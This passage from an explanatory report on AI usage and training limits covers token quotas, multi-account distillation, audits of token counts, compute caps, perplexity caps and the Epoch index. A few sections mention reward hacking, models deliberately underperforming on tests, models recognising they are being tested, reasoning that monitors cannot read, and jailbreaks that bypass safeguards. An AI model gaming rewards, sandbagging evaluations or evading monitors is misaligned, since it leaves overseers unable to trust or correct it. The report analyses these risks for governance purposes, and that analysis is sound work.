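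A quota alone would not be enough to stop misuse, because it can be spread across many accounts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker could easily reach in a few months. A typical account therefore need not have looked unusual or come near a reasonable limit.

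### One user with many accounts

If a job needs D tokens and each account may use Q, the number of accounts required is:

n = D ÷ Q

With a quota of 5 million tokens a day, an attacker could use the 73.1 million tokens of the median Zero Energy attack in one day by spreading them over 15 accounts. With a quota of a million a month, 74 accounts would be enough. Dividing the work might waste some tokens, but the quota's main effect is to make the attacker pay for accounts as well as tokens. If new accounts are free, this adds almost no cost. If each one needs a convincing false identity that costs $50, 74 of them cost $3,700, or 22 times the price of the tokens.

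Several short attempts can even beat one long one. On AISI's example figures, a single 50-million-token attempt succeeds 30% of the time. Twenty-five accounts with 2 million tokens each use the same total, and if every attempt independently had a 5% chance, the probability of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 72%

In practice, the attempts would not be independent. An average success rate of 5% can include some targets that a model nearly always breaks and others that it never breaks on a small budget. A low quota gives the hard targets some protection, even against a person with many accounts, but does little to protect the easy ones.

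Reliable identity checks would make a quota far more effective. The three developers collected 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. If Anthropic could have held each developer to one account with average use, they would have collected about 2,000 in total. Almost any sensible quota would be enough if the company knew that those accounts belonged to three customers. Ansari lists users who spread requests over many identities among the threats to controls on inference, and finds that today's controls hold up only against users of low or medium capability, and only if the company running the model cooperates.

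Even if a quota system could identify every user perfectly, large organisations would still be a problem, because a company with a thousand developers needs a far larger allowance than a company with one. If a public quota rose with the number of employees, someone would have to check that the employees existed. Anyone who stole a login from a real company would also get its allowance. At OpenAI's rate of use, one median attack would add 7% to a single researcher's daily total, which is too little to stand out.

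### Limits on the kind of use

Providers can refuse particular requests instead of capping everyone's tokens. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accurate refusals don't limit other customers, so the median researcher could go on spending $2,400 a day. They can also stop a short, dangerous answer that would use hardly any of a quota.

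Determined people still get round refusals. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's summary of AISI's research, notes that by late 2025 testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they had tried. But finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, went from taking minutes to several hours between two generations of models. That work takes specialists, and most criminals would find skilled labour harder to get than $168 of tokens.

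Refusals also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the attack on its own systems. Trusted access is meant to solve that problem. A quota can't solve it, because changing how much someone can use a model doesn't change which requests the model refuses. OpenAI partly combines the two methods by having Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

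Refusals are less effective against requests that look harmless one at a time. A developer copying a model may ask ordinary programming questions, and a fraudster may ask for a polite letter from a bank. The volume of such requests is often the best clue to misuse. A quota is therefore a reasonable tool against distillation, mass fraud and attacks repeated against hundreds of companies, as long as the provider can tell which accounts belong together. It is a bad tool against a single break-in or a page of instructions for a weapon, because a limit strict enough to prevent either would also stop much of the work people now do with AI.

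Providers could also use the limit to trigger checks. When a new customer's use passed a certain level, the provider would ask who they were and look at what the tokens were for, and would cut them off only if the answers were unsatisfactory. The median OpenAI researcher would pass that check once and carry on working. Someone running thousands of accounts could keep each one below the trigger, so the provider would also have to look for connections between accounts.

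## Whether limits can be measured and enforced

A provider can use its own token counts to check its heaviest users. Token counts are not comparable across companies, so a government that wanted every provider to apply the same limit would need a different measure.

### Why token counts differ

Each developer uses its own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. If one company's tokenizer averages four characters per token and another's averages five, the first company's customers would get 20% less text out of the same token quota. Developers also change tokenizers between models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, according to thezvi.

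Customers never see some of the tokens they use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for it. Ansari reports that OpenAI shows customers only a summary of this reasoning, while Anthropic can return all of it, a summary, or just a cryptographic signature. Someone who gets a one-line answer may have used thousands of tokens from their quota without being able to check any of them.

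Tokens also differ in how much computation they need. A token needs more in a model with more active parameters, and very little if the provider has already cached it. A regulator could weight tokens by computation, but would need to know how many active parameters each model has, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish.

### Auditing a provider's count

Research on checking token counts has so far focused on overcharging. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A provider could report two tokens where the model produced one, and the customer could not prove otherwise. They suggest charging by the character instead, because anyone can count characters.

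*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a statistical test that an outside auditor can run by sending a provider a series of requests. In experiments, the test detected false reporting after fewer than about 70 answers, with a less than 5% chance of accusing an honest provider.

Hidden reasoning is harder to audit because the auditor has no text to count. *CoIn* (Sun et al., 2025) proposes that the provider compute a fingerprint of every hidden token and combine the fingerprints into a single code, which commits the provider to a total. The auditor then requests a few of the fingerprints and checks that they match the code and are relevant to the question. The method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

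Under a quota, a provider that wanted to keep a good customer would instead be tempted to report too few tokens. It could do that by leaving some out of the code. An auditor would have to compare the reported tokens with the customer's payments or the work the chips had done.

Cryptography could eventually make such comparisons unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters. Ansari finds that these proofs still require far too much computation for frontier models. A method that needs less computation is to run the model in a sealed part of the chip that certifies what it is running. Nvidia supports this on its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four providers Ansari studied offers it through its API.

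### What belongs in a compute total

A FLOP is the same unit at every company, but a limit has to define which FLOPs count. SB 53 includes those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Aguirre would also include those used to prepare the training data. Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments that never become part of a model, which a limit on a single training run would not cover.

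Outsiders can be badly wrong about how much compute is used to train a model. Hot Air estimated that training today's leading models took about 10^27 FLOP. In December Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26, and often much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). For those models, the outside estimate was more than ten times too high, and nobody could have corrected it until the company chose to publish this information.

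An inspector who cannot see inside a data centre can still work out the most it could have computed:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

In a year, 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That could be one training run well above SB 53's threshold, ten runs well below it, or a year of serving customers with no training. Counting chips gives an inspector a ceiling on total computation, but the inspector needs other evidence to tell how it was used.

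### Ways of checking from outside

The United States has mostly relied on developers' own reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim to make cloud companies verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks do for account holders. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office a year later. Such checks would suit training, where a few large customers sign up for long jobs, but they would miss companies that own their data centres.

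A registry of chips would cover those companies as well. Few firms make advanced AI chips, so officials could record each chip at the factory and track every sale. Export controls already depend on knowing where chips end up, and these controls have a poor record. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined speed would exceed Aguirre's cap. MIRI's treaty would require far tighter tracking, since it would not allow more than 16 chips to go unmonitored.

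Another approach is to limit the connections between chips, because large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. The United States tried a version of this in October 2022, when it restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times what MIRI's treaty would allow. By then the Commerce Department had dropped the connection test and barred the H800 because of its computing performance.

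That failure is stronger evidence against a modest limit on speed than against the whole idea. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, describes a stricter version in which a chip can connect quickly only to a small, fixed group of other chips. The group could run a model for customers but would be too small to train a frontier model.

Inspectors could also monitor the data that enters and leaves a site and limit how fast it moves. At a limit of 1 megabyte a second and four bytes a token, the site could still send its customers 250,000 tokens a second, or 21.6 billion a day. But a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and would take 2.3 days to send over the same connection. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates of about that size at every step, so two sites could not train such a model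 together over that connection. The limit would also slow down anyone trying to steal the parameters.

But newer training methods exchange data much less often. Ansari warns that these methods can make each site's traffic look like ordinary, non-AI computing. A single large site could also train a model internally without sending much data out. To rule that out, inspectors could record some customer requests and rerun them to check that the chips did the work the company declared. Reruns are most useful if they reproduce the original output exactly, which is the goal of *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*.

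Ansari notes that providers' own location records show the region where a provider sent a request, not the physical chip that answered it. The records therefore do not prove where the work took place.

### Inspectors inside companies

An inspector inside an AI company can find out what its chips are used for, and this method has had the most serious trial so far. METR's investigation at Anthropic produced an estimate that AI was helping the company's models improve about twice as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times around that estimate. Public information could easily have led to a different estimate, because part of the acceleration appears only when the company's unreleased models are included.

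Anthropic's own figures show that an outsider who looked only at the models on sale would underestimate what the company has built. On the company's internal index of general ability, its best model on sale, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. An internal model from November scores 186.3, according to 机器之心. The 6.9-point gap is larger than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

METR could report its conclusion but not all of its evidence. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration and some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR on some of the most important points, though this is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

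Without inspectors, even a simple promise can be impossible to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know whether it really delayed training its next model from November to January. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not see the training begin. The post accepts that the schedule probably changed in some way, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

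According to the same post, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is harder to verify, because safety work is exempt and the company decides what counts as safety work. An evaluator with access to the records could confirm the dates in an afternoon, but would have to understand the research to judge the exemptions.

### How perplexity works

Pachocki's proposal would avoid chips and FLOP altogether and measure the model. To calculate perplexity, a developer shows the model a text that was not in its training data and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p1 to pN:

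log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64. The log-perplexity is then ln 64 ÷ 4, or 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.8. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If a better model raises the second probability to 1/2, the log-perplexity falls to 0.87.

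Researchers usually take this measurement after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. They call the result pretraining loss. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

The tokenizer affects this measure too. If another tokenizer cuts the same text into three tokens instead of four and the model still gives the whole text a probability of 1/64, the log-perplexity rises from 1.04 to 1.39, although the model is no worse at predicting the text. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this effect. The result would still depend on the test text, because computer code is more predictable than conversation.

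### Pachocki's case and his caveats

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that perplexity has tracked a wide range of abilities. GPT-2 set a record for perplexity and could write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 improved on that record and could learn a task from a few examples. GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the tests researchers had used for those models, which made the tests nearly useless, but perplexity still distinguished it from its successors. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, when the model can't yet do much as an agent.

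He thinks an early warning matters because AI may soon speed up research on pretraining. Because a sudden run of mathematical results came at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, he thinks pretraining research could see a similar burst as soon as 2027. He doubts that safety research will keep pace.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model stood at 0.732 in November. At the new rate, its successors would reach 0.70, the start of the range where Pachocki expects further new abilities, in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured its models could have produced the apparent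 acceleration. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

Pachocki lists several difficulties with his own measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also misses progress outside pretraining, especially the large gains from letting a model reason before it answers.

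His last caveat is that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, though there must be a floor because nobody can predict a text perfectly. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if the floor is 0.30. Companies that agreed to stop at 0.68 would not know how close to the floor that was.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports some of the same doubts from others. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's head of AI says the companies' scores are not directly comparable. Testing the models on the same text would help with this second problem.

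### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing loss figures for the company's own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of loss with general ability, which he measures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

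| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Among OpenAI's models, a 2024 industry agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

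Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer gives up little by raising it. The developer could change how training ends, train the model partly on a different objective, or test it on text in an unfamiliar format. Reinforcement learning could then make the model just as capable as before.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could get around a perplexity limit. The developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but to catch subtler versions, auditors would have to read the training code, examine the data and perhaps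 train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, they might disagree with the company about whether an unusual training method was cheating.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments that reward a model for succeeding at tasks. If one accidentally rewards cheating, more training makes the cheating worse. He adds that, among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour. Their scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

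Four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so some of its good behaviour may have been a response to being tested. Stronger pretraining is also risky because it lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is somewhat harder to follow than its predecessors'. Kaplan expects stronger monitoring models to make up for this, but he has not shown that they will.

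His argument is strongest against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so their positions are closer than the headlines suggested. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists what Kaplan would add: tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside companies, and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one.

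Larsen and colleagues would accept even the simple version if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect companies to improve the standard over time, but they worry that while it holds, researchers would keep finding better training methods that nobody could use yet. If a company broke the agreement, or somebody stole the methods, progress could jump. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too, which would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as forbidden research.

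### The Epoch index as a yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most obvious alternative, since it measures finished models. It combines many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that schools use to compare pupils who sat different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it places models and tests on one scale. Evaluators can therefore score a model that has taken only some of the tests. In its simplest form, a model of ability C taking a test of difficulty D should get this share of the questions right:

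share correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 0.1 and the difficulty is 140. A model at 150 would get 73% right, one at 160 would get 88%, and one at 170 would get 95%. The last ten points of ability add only seven percentage points to the score, which is why a single test stops being informative as models improve. The index can keep measuring stronger models as long as researchers keep adding harder tests.

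The index also captures progress that perplexity misses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. By contrast, METR found that OpenAI's loss was falling several times faster in 2026 but saw no comparable acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心. There is no fixed conversion between the two measures, so a limit on one cannot replace a limit on the other.

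The index would be awkward as a legal limit. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether that model was allowed. The score also averages across subjects, so a model that is exceptionally good at hacking could stay under the limit if its other scores were ordinary. And evaluators learn the score only after the developer has built the model.

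Kaplan argues that companies would find this measure harder to game. A developer that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and an auditor could catch a lie. But a company's most capable model may be one it doesn't sell, and the company could make that model underperform in tests without losing customers. An auditor with inside access would still have a good chance of noticing, because employees would be using the model for work it had failed to do in the tests.

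### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's review covers the whole range of controls on models in use. Of its twenty mechanisms, six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that the monitoring is honest, and seven restrict use. Ansari compared them with the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon's cloud service, as it stood in May 2026. Ansari gave each mechanism one of four ratings, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and chose the more cautious rating where the evidence was unclear.

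Fifteen of the twenty were rated deployable, including token counts, customer accounts, output filters and rate limits. Two more needed a few years of engineering. Another two had the basic research behind them but lacked key components, a stage Ansari's scale puts at roughly five to ten years away. One, measuring the energy used by each request, was speculative. A deployable rating means that at least one major provider already sells or runs the underlying technology, not that a regulator could trust the results.

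Ansari assessed how each mechanism would hold up against twelve kinds of opponent, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company running the model, the user, and someone who retrains it. Ansari rated thirteen mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. Rate limits did fairly well, with ratings of adequate against two kinds of opponent, partly effective against four and inadequate against none. The other six kinds of opponent did not apply to rate limits.

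The worst result was for a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Ansari rated none of the twenty mechanisms adequate in this case, three partly effective, and seventeen inadequate. Rate limits were among the three, but that rating seems too high because a state that controls the servers can raise its own limit and report any count it chooses. Other countries would need evidence that doesn't come from the state's own software, such as inspections or counts of its chips.

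These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second reviewer rechecked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed on five, and was one step stricter on the other two. The usual agreement statistic, weighted so that small disagreements count for less, was 0.74 out of 1, which is good. Without the weighting it was 0.53, and seven cases are too few to be sure of either figure. Some of the evidence also dates quickly. Ansari counted one evaluation service that OpenAI had scheduled to shut down at the end of November.

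### The privacy cost

Checks on use affect everyone who types a question, rather than the small number of companies affected by checks on training. Providers already keep a lot of data about their users. Ansari found that OpenAI kept abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and Google for up to 90. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances. Ansari notes that these checks are less strict than those banks must use to identify customers, so a strict quota would require more checking.

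How much more providers would need to know about their users depends on what the authorities want to find out. A monthly token total, like an electricity bill, reveals little about a person. To tell whether someone is defending a network or attacking it, a provider has to look at the requests, and people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Some business customers pay for arrangements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data. Those arrangements would have to end, or regulators would have to accept that they could not investigate those customers afterwards.

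Enforcing a national quota would require adding up each person's use across all AI companies, since people can open accounts with several. No provider has that total today. The simplest way to get it is a central register of who used which AI service and how much, but hackers, governments and divorce lawyers would have reason to seek those records.

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to avoid such a register. A public agency could use David Chaum's blind signatures to give each person the same number of digital vouchers every month. A provider could confirm that a voucher was genuine and unspent without learning whose it was. But an attacker could buy vouchers from people who didn't need them. The provider would also find it harder to see that a thousand accounts belonged to one customer, which it must know for a quota to be useful against distillation and mass fraud.

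## Whether limits hold as capable AI gets cheaper

A fixed limit on training compute would weaken over time, even if inspectors could count every FLOP. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so developers need less compute each year to build a model of a given ability. A limit that blocks a dangerous model today may allow an equally dangerous one in a few years.

### How fast the requirement falls

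If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall from C0 to C1 is:

years = ln(C0 ÷ C1) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose an ability takes 10^27 FLOP today, the cap Aguirre proposes, and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The requirement would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 6.3 years (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3).

Threefold a year may be too low an estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho estimates the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

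| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 |
| 50-fold | 1.8 |

Other estimates are just as far apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate at two to six times a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at 60 times by giving some levels of ability more weight than others. Ho blames the disagreement on poor data, since developers often don't reveal how much compute they used.

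If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold a year, a regulator would have to lower a cap of 10^27 floating-point operations to 10^24 within three years to keep up. The cap would then forbid training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and the regulator would have more developers to police every year.

A cap that everyone obeyed might weaken more slowly than these rates suggest. Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, some of it written by larger models, and from methods that help most in large training runs. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If nobody could build larger models, developers would lose some of these gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme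 case in which new methods pay off only with more compute, so abilities eventually stop improving if compute stops growing.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. But the compute needed for a modest score on a broad test of knowledge fell 50-fold among the main developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with smaller ones included. A cap on training compute is therefore better at limiting the best models than at stopping others from reproducing existing abilities.

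Limits on spending also weaken as AI gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better methods cut the price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions about 3.2-fold a year, and cheaper hardware cuts it another 1.3-fold. If the price of hacking fell at the same rate, the $168 break-in that AISI measured would cost about $40 after one year and $10 after two.

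### Longer answers instead of larger training runs

As Ansari warned, developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute for each answer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a simple model of this trade-off, in which performance stays the same if training compute is halved and the compute for each answer is doubled. In that model, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute would need ten times as much compute for each answer to match performance.

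Paying ten times as much for inference would be ruinous for a company with millions of customers, because it pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. It would matter much less to someone who wants a single successful attack, since ten times $168 is only $1,680.

The trade has limits. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that extra inference brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that if a dangerous ability required a lot of inference, only large sites could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those sites under a compute treaty.

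### Whether a cap would slow research

Finding better methods also takes compute, so a cap might slow the research that would make it less effective. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea and found little support. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a cap, so the result goes against the institute's interest.

Barnett listed 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware, where the paper gave enough detail. Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could still have made under two kinds of cap:

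- A FLOP cap limits the operations a researcher may use over a period, for example 10^21 a month.
- A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips a researcher may own and use, for example to that of five H100s.

A cap on total FLOP and a cap on hardware would stop different research. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% efficiency could perform in 28 hours. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware as fast as 50 H100s, so a strict hardware cap would have blocked it even though a FLOP cap would have allowed it.

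A FLOP cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would still have allowed about half of the improvements, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically.

The study probably makes caps look weaker than they would be. It leaves out failed experiments, most of the later work to check that methods succeed at large scale, everything that closed companies keep secret, and reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. The compute behind each improvement was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so by 2028 a cap of 10^24 FLOP or 1,000 H100s might slow research noticeably, though researchers under a cap would learn to use less compute.

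MIRI's draft treaty restricts some research for this reason. In 2026 Barnett wrote that governments would probably need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. The restrictions would be much harder to enforce once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Whether small developers catch up

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that keeps spending $1,000 on each training run with one that multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. They assume that both developers gain 1.4-fold a year from cheaper hardware and 2.8-fold from better methods. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the large one's about fourteenfold.

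They estimate each model's loss, or log-perplexity, from its effective compute C:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is a floor that no model can get below. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, so the improvements keep getting smaller. If both developers start at 10^20 FLOP, the formula gives:

| Years | Large developer's compute advantage | Gap in loss |
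|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The small developer would almost catch up even if the large developer kept up its spending for 20 years, which nobody could do. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on total compute may not keep frontier abilities rare. They concede that the real data on training are inconclusive and that their model may fail where AI learns from its own experience or competes against other AI.

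Their later paper with Fogelson and Brown shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure of performance. The gap eventually closes on any score with a maximum, but on a score without one, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is extremely slow, since squaring the compute raises this double logarithm by only 0.69.

The gap between the same two models can be small on one measure and large on another. Suppose a job has many steps and any mistake ruins it. A small developer's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and a large developer's model in 0.1%. On a ten-step job, the small developer's model succeeds about 90% of the time and the large developer's about 99%. But the longest job the small developer's model can finish half the time is about 69 steps, compared with about 693 for the large developer's.

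Now suppose both models become ten times more reliable. Their success rates on the ten-step job are then 99% and 99.9%, so the gap has shrunk from nine percentage points to one. But their longest jobs now have 693 and 6,931 steps, so the gap between them has grown tenfold.

The two papers differ on whether there is a level of ability beyond which further improvement no longer matters. If there is, small developers catch up in every way that matters, but if more ability is always worth having, whoever can keep outspending the rest stays ahead.

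Some dangers arise at a fixed level of capability. A model that can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen is already dangerous, and on this account a compute limit only delays the day when small developers have one too. In a contest between attackers and defenders, the outcome depends on whose model is better. Fogelson and colleagues compare this with chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion but a stronger engine can still beat the smartphone. Restricting a rival's compute can preserve that kind of lead for much longer.

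### Models that anyone can download

Most people can catch up with the best closed models by downloading an open-weight model instead of training their own. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

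How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what people measure. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the leading open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six or seven months earlier. AISI estimates the lag for hacking at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer figure may be closer to the real gap.

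On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the leading models. But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Both can be true if the leading models have improved a great deal in a short time.

A provider's quota cannot limit use of a downloaded model, because the person running it sends the provider no requests to count. The developer cannot recall the copy either. If downloadable models trailed Mythos Preview in hacking ability by the usual six or seven months, anyone could have downloaded its equivalent by about November, whatever limits Anthropic placed on its own customers.

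Hardware is still an obstacle to running the best open models. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI chips for running it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the best open model overall. A criminal with one chip is therefore well over four months behind the leading models.

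People can rent chips by the hour, and many companies will run an open model for anyone who pays. A government could apply a quota to those companies too, but only within its own borders. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of them. Customers who reached a strict American quota could easily switch to an open model hosted abroad.

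### The November rule on rented chips

The US government has tried to slow the training of Chinese models. Chinese developers could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets these rentals. It also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

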